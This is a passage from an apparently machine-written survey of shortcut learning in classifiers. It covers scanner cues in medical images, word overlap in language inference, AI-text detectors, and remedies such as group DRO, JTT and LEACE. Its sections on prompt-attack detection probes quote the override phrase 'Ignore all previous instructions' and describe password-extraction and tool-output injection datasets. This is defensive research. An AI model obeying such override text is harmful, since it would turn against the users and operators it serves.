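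They corrected the images of patients from two of the scanners for these faults, then trained a network to tell the scanners apart, which it did perfectly (AUC 1.0). Given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the image, it reached an AUC of 0.98 using all the laser's wavelengths and 0.74 using one. The patients came from two separate studies, so if each study used its own scanner, differences in patients or procedure may also have helped the network.

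Other networks learned to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries. The researchers measured the link between scanner and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 or −1 if the scanner fully determines the diagnosis. When both scanners and both diagnoses are equally common, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the images from one scanner are of patients with the disease, compared with 25% from the other.

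A network trained with a link of this strength did well on test images where the link was as strong or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. A network trained without any link performed about equally well on every test set, so the images contained usable signs of the disease. At the maximum strength, networks diagnosed the disease in everyone examined on one scanner and in no one examined on the other.

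A spurious cue can therefore stay useful for years. A clinic that always sent its sicker patients to the same scanner would see no loss of performance until it replaced the scanner or changed its routine. These images also contain spurious cues other than hardware. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already linked shortcut learning to sex bias in photoacoustic imaging.

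### Word overlap and stronger pretraining

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of language inference that deliberately includes pairs where the cue and the label conflict. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so word overlap always suggests that the hypothesis follows. It does follow in half of the pairs, as when "The tourist and the guide waited" implies "The guide waited", but not in the other half, as in the earlier example where the lawyer slept, not the judge.

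A model that only matches words follows a consistent rule, but it scores 50%, the same as guessing, because it gets every pair in the first half right and every pair in the second half wrong. BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, came close to this pattern in 2019, although BERT did well on MNLI's own test set.

The newer models in Delaunay's audit did much better, but the smallest one's 66% accuracy could still be a poor result. If half of the pairs were conflicts and this model got all the others right, it got only 32% of the conflicts right. Those models also differ in size and training data, so the audit doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better pretraining.

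BERT and RoBERTa are easier to compare, because Ravuru and Srivastava trained both on MNLI. RoBERTa had stronger pretraining and relied on fewer of the ten cues, but it still used all three measures of word overlap. Pretraining on more text may make core features such as grammar more available, but it doesn't change the link between word overlap and the label in the fine-tuning data.

The kind of pretraining can matter more than the amount. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (October 2026) describes an experiment at Case Western Reserve University with two networks that estimate how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystal forms. The networks use X-ray diffraction images, which show how a material scatters X-rays. Both were trained on ImageNet photographs and then on the same 250 real diffraction images. Between these two stages, one was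 also trained on simulated diffraction images.

Two networks, one trained on simulations before real data and one trained without simulations, were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and heatmaps showed that the network trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the patterns that a crystal's structure produces. The simulations presumably made those patterns easier to use before the network was trained on noisy data from a real instrument. Two networks are a small sample, and these estimate amounts instead of sorting inputs into classes, but they show that networks with similar test scores can rely on different features.

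### Prompt attacks from an unseen dataset

When nobody knows which cue to vary, a developer can use leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which means training a classifier on all the datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin did this with probes that detect prompt attacks, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds.

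The usual alternative, cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into five parts, each of which serves once as the test set, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. A probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

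Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset also in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
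| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe's false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A likely reason is that, without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks, which would make the email format a cue for "attack". On Mosscap, which contains only attacks, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

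Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. But this can't fully explain the gap, because it averaged 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both.

Some of the loss may come from missing types of attack rather than from shortcuts. Mosscap supplies all the password attacks in the collection, so a probe trained without it gets no examples of them. To check how much this matters, Fomin also left out whole categories. Accuracy on openly harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when the training data contained no other requests of that kind. For attacks hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs, it hardly changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on other datasets of hidden attacks had evidently helped little with the one left out, which suggests that differences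 between datasets matter there, not just a missing type of attack.

The AUC of 0.912 also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.7 from one may correspond to 0.5 from another, and such mismatches lower the combined AUC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between rounds. This doesn't affect the accuracies in the table, which use a fixed threshold, although a badly placed threshold could account for some of those errors.

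Larger language models did not remove the gap:

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not measured | 0.910 |

The two small Qwen models did worst, but the Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion. Results on single datasets were even less predictable. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools, recall was 98.9% with the smaller Llama, at most 65% with the larger Llama using the same kind of activations, and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. The task was the same for all three models, and cross-validation showed no such differences between the two on which Fomin ran it.

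### Features that need one particular dataset

To find out which features caused trouble, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The coefficient retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minimum over all i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe. When datasets are left out one at a time, its weight stays at 1.9 or above for most of them but falls to 0.2 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. A negative retention means that the feature switches from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

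Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, so comparing frequencies alone would not have identified them as shortcuts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was missing.

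A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose its weight without Mosscap, because it wouldn't help classify the rest of the training data, yet it would be a core feature for that kind of attack. Weights can also move between features that carry the same information without changing the probe's decisions.

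Removing all 14 features changed the AUC on unseen datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. The result doesn't rule it out either, because the probe's many thousands of other features may have supplied the same dataset-specific information once these were gone.

A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in Llama's raw activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. For example, instructions inside a tool's output are typical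 of InjecAgent and are also what makes its prompts attacks. Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including this one, and their effects ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points, which is too little to close the gap between familiar and unseen datasets.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Developers train detectors of AI-written text on particular collections of writing, but teachers use them on essays by students whose writing those collections may not represent. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts the best-known example, an experiment published in 2023 by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

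Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. For a text of n words, where the model gives word i a probability of pᵢ,

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people who use a limited vocabulary and familiar constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, perplexity rose and the share flagged fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-written text. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because ChatGPT changed other features too, but the detectors were clearly responding to something other than who wrote the essay.

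These detectors are outdated, and Schnell cautions against applying the figures to current ones. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors for one graduate admissions exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Jiang and colleagues used perplexity too, but trained and tested on essays from the same exam, so the detectors could learn what human answers to that exam look like.

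A detector can also do worse on new text because human and AI writing are harder to tell apart there. Schnell gives the lowest average error that any detector could reach when half of the texts are human:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 1 if people and the AI system never produce the same text, and 0 if both produce each text equally often. At a TV of 0.8, even the best possible detector would be wrong 10% of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts. If a new kind of essay has a lower TV, accuracy may fall even if the detector uses no shortcut.

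### When the new test is simply harder

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors across two collections of texts. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and a lot of fiction, while COLING covers a wider range that includes Wikipedia and Reddit. The detectors were four models simpler than neural networks. They used 30 measurements of each text, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs, which makes their decisions easier to inspect. The table shows their F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives the score for flagging every text as AI, calculated from the numbers of human and AI texts in the test sets.

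| Model | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Flag everything | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

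Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on PAN learned patterns specific to that collection. XGBoost provides better evidence of a loss than the support vector machine does, since it scored 11 points lower on COLING when trained on PAN than when trained on COLING. The support vector machine trained on PAN fell from 97 to 77 on COLING, but the same model trained on COLING also scored 77 there, so most of the fall may reflect a harder test.

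In the other direction, models trained on COLING scored about the same on PAN as on COLING, or higher, and Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that varied training data may have made these models more robust. But the models scored 13 to 19 points lower on PAN than models trained on PAN, and only logistic regression beat the score for flagging everything by more than two points. A fair measure of the loss compares a model's score on new data with the score, on the same test set, of a model trained on that kind of data.

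F1 also hid how poor some of these detectors were. The random forest trained on COLING, when tested on 10,000 texts from the same dataset, flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones as AI, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 was still about 80 because most of the texts were AI-written and it missed few of those.

The researchers used SHAP to find what the models relied on. On PAN, the most influential measurement was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text. In COLING, human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, but the ones it wrongly flagged had a median of 1, the same as correctly flagged AI texts. If the model relies on line breaks, it could flag a person's essay just because the line breaks were lost in pasting. Adding and removing line breaks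 in the same texts would test this.

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the measurements most useful within a collection are also the ones most easily upset by a change of data. There may be a simpler explanation for part-of-speech diversity, the top measurement on PAN. The researchers define it as an entropy, and its average is about 2 in PAN but 12 in COLING. Even with 50 kinds of tag, an entropy in bits can't exceed about 5.6. These figures suggest that they calculated it differently for the two collections, which could make a detector fail on COLING even if the measurement were sound.

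On a third collection, Ghostbuster, the support vector machine trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64, but combining all four PAN-trained models gave 95. Here too, the measurements evidently held useful information about the new texts, which the support vector machine alone did not capture well.

The results changed again on texts from new AI systems. The PAN-trained support vector machine missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING-trained random forest missed 18% of the Gemini texts and about 3% of the others. This test contained no human texts, so it favours detectors that flag nearly everything, as the random forest did.

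### Were the "human" texts free of AI help?

A flagged text is a false positive only if no AI helped to write it, and researchers often can't be sure of that for recent writing. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a 2019 detector from OpenAI on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, with 1.7% and 1.2% flagged.

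The difference is statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic. The posts run from 2010 to 2024, so AI may have written some of them. Posts from 2020 onwards were no more likely to be flagged than older ones, so AI use is unlikely to explain the gap, though a detector built for GPT-2 could easily miss text from newer models. Perplexity doesn't explain the gap either, because it was slightly higher in the posts from autism forums.

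*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used publication dates to separate the two possibilities. It tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 336 from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The paper calls these flag rates rather than false positive rates, because the people who wrote the later abstracts may have used AI.

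Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. The writing style of political science and theology can't be enough on its own to get an abstract flagged, because the detectors flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in those two fields. But the older abstracts may have been an easy test if the companies trained their detectors on similar papers from before ChatGPT.

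Another experiment in the study makes AI help a plausible explanation for the flags on recent abstracts. When Gemini 3 Flash polished the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. If AI had polished 23% of the recent abstracts in the same way, Pangram would have flagged about 15% of all the recent abstracts and GPTZero about 9% without any false positives, which matches what they reported. A change in how people write since 2015 could also raise the rates, but it would have to affect the two detectors in the same proportion.

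## Which remedies reduce the reliance, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that a prompt-attack detector relies on the word "ignore" could delete it from every message. That would end the reliance, but it would also remove good evidence from messages such as "Ignore all previous instructions". Most remedies are therefore designed to weaken the link between the cue and the label without hiding the cue. They change the training data, the loss, the trained network or its attribution scores.

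### Balancing the groups

The word "ignore" predicts the label because attacks with it and harmless messages without it far outnumber attacks without it and harmless messages with it. If all four groups are the same size, the word alone doesn't predict the label.

The simplest way to balance the groups is to discard examples from the larger ones, but this can waste most of the data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and only 56 in its smallest group, so four equal groups would leave 224 images, less than 5% of the total. Giving the rare examples more weight keeps all the data. But a large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is near zero, the gradients are so small that even multiplying them by 20 has little effect.

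A developer can also add training examples, as Li and Liu did when they trained InjecGuard on 1,000 harmless prompts containing trigger words. Ravuru and Srivastava had hundreds of counterfactual edits but did not train on them, partly because edited text can introduce new patterns. For example, if one language model writes all the harmless messages that contain "ignore", the classifier may learn to treat that model's style as a sign that a message is harmless.

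### Minimising the worst group's loss

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average with the loss of the worst group:

loss = maximum over groups of (average loss within the group)

The method is called group DRO, for distributionally robust optimisation. As training proceeds, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

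At first, Group DRO barely helped on two of three datasets. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so even the worst group had a loss near zero, which left almost nothing to correct. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks could memorise the exceptions. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender.

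| Dataset | Training | Standard | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Full | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | Full | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping on its own made standard training much worse on the images, because a network that can't memorise the exceptions gets them wrong. With early stopping, group DRO was up to 3 percentage points less accurate on average than standard training. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example.

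### Learning from early mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the cue in the training set. Its method, JTT, first trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full dataset, with those examples repeated many times. If the first model has mostly learned the cue, its mistakes should include many examples where the cue is misleading.

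On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes. On MNLI its share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, so the second model mostly repeated other examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Standard | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
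| MNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT still needs someone to know the cue. Liu and colleagues chose its settings, such as when to stop training the first model, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set labelled for the cue. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is worse than standard training. The validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough.

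### Training beside a model that gets only the cues

A method called product of experts starts from a list of cues. A small "bias-only" model receives just the cues, such as whether a message contains "ignore", and learns to predict the label from them. The main model receives the whole message, and training minimises the loss of the two models' combined prediction:

combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

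With two classes, this amounts to adding their logits. After training, the developer throws the bias-only model away.

Suppose the bias-only model contributes a margin of 3 when the cue is right and −3 when it is wrong. If the main model starts at 0, the factor that scales each example's gradient is sigmoid(−3) = 0.047 in the first case and sigmoid(3) = 0.953 in the second. Examples where the cue misleads therefore affect the main model's updates about 20 times as strongly. Learning the cue would reduce the loss only a little, because the bias-only model already uses it. The drawback is that the main model also learns less from the many examples where the cue is right, even though their core features are just as useful.

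### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far rest on the assumption that the network has to learn something new. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on a shortcut had already learned the core features. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then measured each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

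| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that scored 38% could recognise birds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had the features it needed but gave them too little weight.

Suppose a classifier's logit for "waterbird" is 4 × background + 2 × bird, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A duck in a forest has a logit of −4 + 2 = −2, so the classifier wrongly labels it a landbird. On a plain grey background, the background feature is 0 and the logit is 2, so the classifier labels the duck correctly. If the weights change to 1 for background and 4 for bird, the duck in the forest has a logit of −1 + 4 = 3 and is also labelled correctly.

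In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains the network as usual, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one on a small set of examples with groups of equal size. The last layer is a linear classifier, so retraining it takes only minutes. It can only reweight features it receives from earlier layers, so if the retrained network can tell birds apart against misleading backgrounds, those layers must already have been supplying information about the bird.

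The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, which could explain why its features represented birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the cue. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer still recovered the core feature when that feature was clothing or another digit, but worked less well for cars and trucks unless the digit had mismatched the label in at least 1% of the training images. So a network can learn a weaker feature but fail to use it when a stronger one is present, though in the hardest case it also learned the weaker feature less well.

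*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states that last-layer retraining assumes standard training learns features well and independently of one another. This doesn't always hold at the last layer, because networks sometimes discard important features before it, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. Retraining on features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

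### Erasing a cue from the activations

*LEACE* (2023) presents a way to remove a cue's linear trace from a network's activations while changing them as little as possible. If the developer knows whether each input contains the cue, the formula for one activation x is

x′ = x − Cov(x, c) / Var(c) × (c − average of c)

Here c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. The fraction equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. If those averages are 5 and 1 and half of the messages contain "ignore", the formula subtracts 2 from the activation of each message with the word and adds 2 to that of each other message, so both averages become 3.

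The usual version of concept erasure doesn't need labels showing which new inputs contain the cue. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a yes-or-no cue, this version removes at most one direction from the activations. A linear classifier trained on the result can't predict the cue better than a constant guess, but a nonlinear one might.

Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose an activation starts at 0 and rises by 3 for attacks and by 1 for messages containing "ignore". Half of the messages contain the word, and attacks make up 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The activation then averages 3.7 for messages with the word and 0.3 for messages without it. The formula removes the whole gap of 3.4, although the word itself contributed only 1. Harmless messages with the word end up 2.4 lower than harmless messages without it, so the word now counts as evidence that a message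 is harmless. Erasing the cue separately among attacks and among harmless messages would avoid this, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes the two kinds of erasure.

### The same cues, eight training methods

Ravuru and Srivastava compared many of these methods on BERT and RoBERTa in August 2026, mostly using cues their own pipeline found. They didn't run group DRO, and the closest method they tested was SCER, which combines a worst-group loss with a penalty on directions linked to the cue. The table shows accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. HANS is a language-inference test in which word overlap is misleading in half of the pairs.

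| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Last layer retrained | 51.3% | 75.1% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
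| SCER | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| LEACE | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| JTT | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |

The HANS figures for last-layer retraining use Kirichenko and colleagues' original recipe, while the CivilComments figures use a more stable variant. JTT has no CivilComments results because BERT got only about 3% of the comments wrong, which left too few mistakes for JTT to learn from.

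Product of experts with reweighting, which also gives more weight to examples from rare groups, raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points and lowered its score on MNLI's own test data by at most 1.2 points. But BERT still got most of the misleading pairs wrong. Its accuracy on them rose from 5% to 37% on average, and only from 1% to 19% on pairs like the earlier one about the lawyer and the judge. The overall score implies that accuracy on the other half of HANS fell from about 99% to 93%, although the paper reports it as above 97%.

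LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. Some remedies also lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks. When the researchers used the BERT models to sort news by topic without further training, accuracy was about 6 points lower after product of experts and 13 points lower after JTT. However, JTT raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the same task by 9 points. The BERT results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

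### Why the ranking reverses

Last-layer retraining was the best method on CivilComments but did almost nothing on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to how the cues relate to the labels. On CivilComments, the cues all point to "toxic", and the earlier layers already do well at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. In language inference, different cues point to each of the three labels, and a new last layer may be too simple to correct them all. HANS also depends on grammar, and if BERT's earlier layers don't pass that information on, retraining the last layer can't recover it.

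Retraining the last layer made BERT less sensitive to the cues on MNLI. Editing out a cue changed its predicted probability by 62% less on average. But accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points overall, and from 62% to 38% on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation. The smaller change in probability doesn't prove that BERT switched to core features, because edits also change the probabilities less when a model becomes less confident about everything.

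On CivilComments, some of the gain may come from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments rather than from reducing reliance on identity words. Standard BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its biggest problem was missing toxic comments. Retraining on equal-sized groups makes about half of the data toxic, which should make the classifier more likely to flag any comment. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO here.

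Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments supports this. They repeated product of experts with ten cues chosen by simple word statistics, all of them insults. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose to 69.3%, higher than with their own list, which included identity terms. Because the insults were already accounted for, the main model presumably learned more from toxic comments without them. A developer could lower the original model's threshold and compare it with the retrained model to find out how much of the improvement comes from flagging comments more readily.

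### Which errors go up

Last-layer retraining lowered BERT's average accuracy on CivilComments from 92.6% to 91.0%, which is 16 more errors per 1,000 comments. If 80 of every 1,000 comments are toxic and recall rose by 13 points on all of them, as it did in the worst group, the classifier would catch about 10 more toxic comments per 1,000. To make 16 more errors overall, it would also have to flag about 26 more harmless ones.

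Product of experts had a different trade-off, which depended on the cues. Compared with the average of three simpler cue lists, Ravuru and Srivastava's list made BERT wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identity groups, raising its accuracy on them by 0.1 to 6.1 points. The gains were largest for comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. But BERT also missed more toxic comments about each group, and its accuracy on those fell by 0.9 to 5.9 points.

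That comparison is between cue lists, so it doesn't show how product of experts changes each kind of error relative to standard training. But accuracy averaged over all 16 groups was almost the same for both methods, at 77.6% and 77.7%. Since the worst group improved by about 7 points, accuracy must have fallen in other groups.

### Penalising attribution

A developer can also penalise a classifier during training for giving chosen words too much attribution. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with BERT and 25 group terms such as "muslim" and "black". They added a penalty to the usual loss:

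loss = usual loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the group terms in the text

The score φ(w) is the average change in the logit for "hate" when the researchers hide the word w and vary the words around it. Reducing this average to zero still lets w affect the logit in particular contexts, whereas deleting w would not.

They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. To measure false positives, they used 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the same terms, and assumed that none of them was hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiment. The table gives the original result first and the replication second:

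| Method | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70%, 65% | 67%, 58% | 22%, 30% |
| Group terms deleted | 68%, 60% | 60%, 56% | 10%, 16% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70%, 62% | 69%, 66% | 17%, 25% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64%, – | 69%, – | 10%, – |

In the original study, the strong penalty reduced false alarms on news articles as much as deleting the words did, without the loss of recall that deletion caused. But it lowered precision on Gab. The Gab test set had 1,586 posts, 372 of them hateful, so these averages imply that false alarms on Gab rose from about 107 to 143, while those on news articles fell by more than half.

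Purohit and colleagues found weaker detection on Gab and say that they could not reproduce the higher recall. But their BERT without any remedy also did worse, so it is fairer to compare results within the replication. There, the weak penalty had a recall of 66%, compared with 56% for deleting the words, which is similar to the original finding. In the experiments with Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92% to 95% in the original study but lowered it from 92% to 91% in the replication.

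### Hiding the evidence, and improving the explanation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, used attribution to edit the training images instead. Their method finds regions whose removal would push the network towards a competing class, such as the head of a goose that the network might mistake for a coot without it. It blurs or fills in those regions, keeps the label "goose", and trains on both the original and the edited image. The method doesn't require anyone to name a cue, but training took about 1.5 times as long as usual.

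With CLIP, a pretrained image model, accuracy rose from 71% to 77% on ImageNet and from 32% to 50% on artistic versions of the same objects, such as cartoons. The researchers had frozen CLIP and trained only a linear layer on top, so here too the useful features were already present. A ResNet-101's accuracy on the artistic images rose much less, from 36.8% to 38.4%. These tests involve no planted cues, so they don't show whether the networks stopped using a particular shortcut.

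In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted cues in images of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The cue was either the background, a coloured square in the corner or a tint over the whole image. They compared penalising attribution outside the clothing with training on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing.

The penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for the square and the background, which are easy to separate from the clothing, and less well for the tint. All these gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its score on the same test images.

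A network can keep such a penalty low and still rely on the cue. In the earlier example of a message that contained "ignore" twice, a penalty on the slope would be zero because the slope was zero, even though the hidden unit still depended on the word.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, meaning whether the features with the highest attribution scores are the ones that change the output most when replaced. When the background matched the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made a ResNet-18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the fidelity of all six attribution methods fell. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights the coloured square can be perfectly faithful to a network that relies on it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether heatmaps look better, whether the network relies less on a cue, and whether the attribution is more faithful.

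### What the developer must know in advance

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Balancing, group DRO | The cue's presence or absence in every training example |
| JTT | The same, but only for a small validation set |
| Product of experts | A list of cues that a program can detect |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set of examples with balanced groups |
| LEACE | Labels for the cue on the examples used to fit it |
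| Attribution penalty | A list of words, or an outline of the object in each image |
| Masking deciding regions | No information about the cue |

A program can supply some group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used one-line rules to form the groups for last-layer retraining. With these groups, BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups. But rules help only with cues that a person or program has already found. Fomin tried seven fixes for prompt-attack probes, where the differences between datasets were hard to name, and they barely narrowed the gap on unseen datasets.

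### When another cue takes over

Removing one cue can make a network rely on another. While the word "ignore" keeps the loss low, training barely changes the weights of other features. Without that word, those weights keep changing until another feature reduces the loss. The network will then rely on the most available feature that remains, which could be the word "disregard" or the length of the message.

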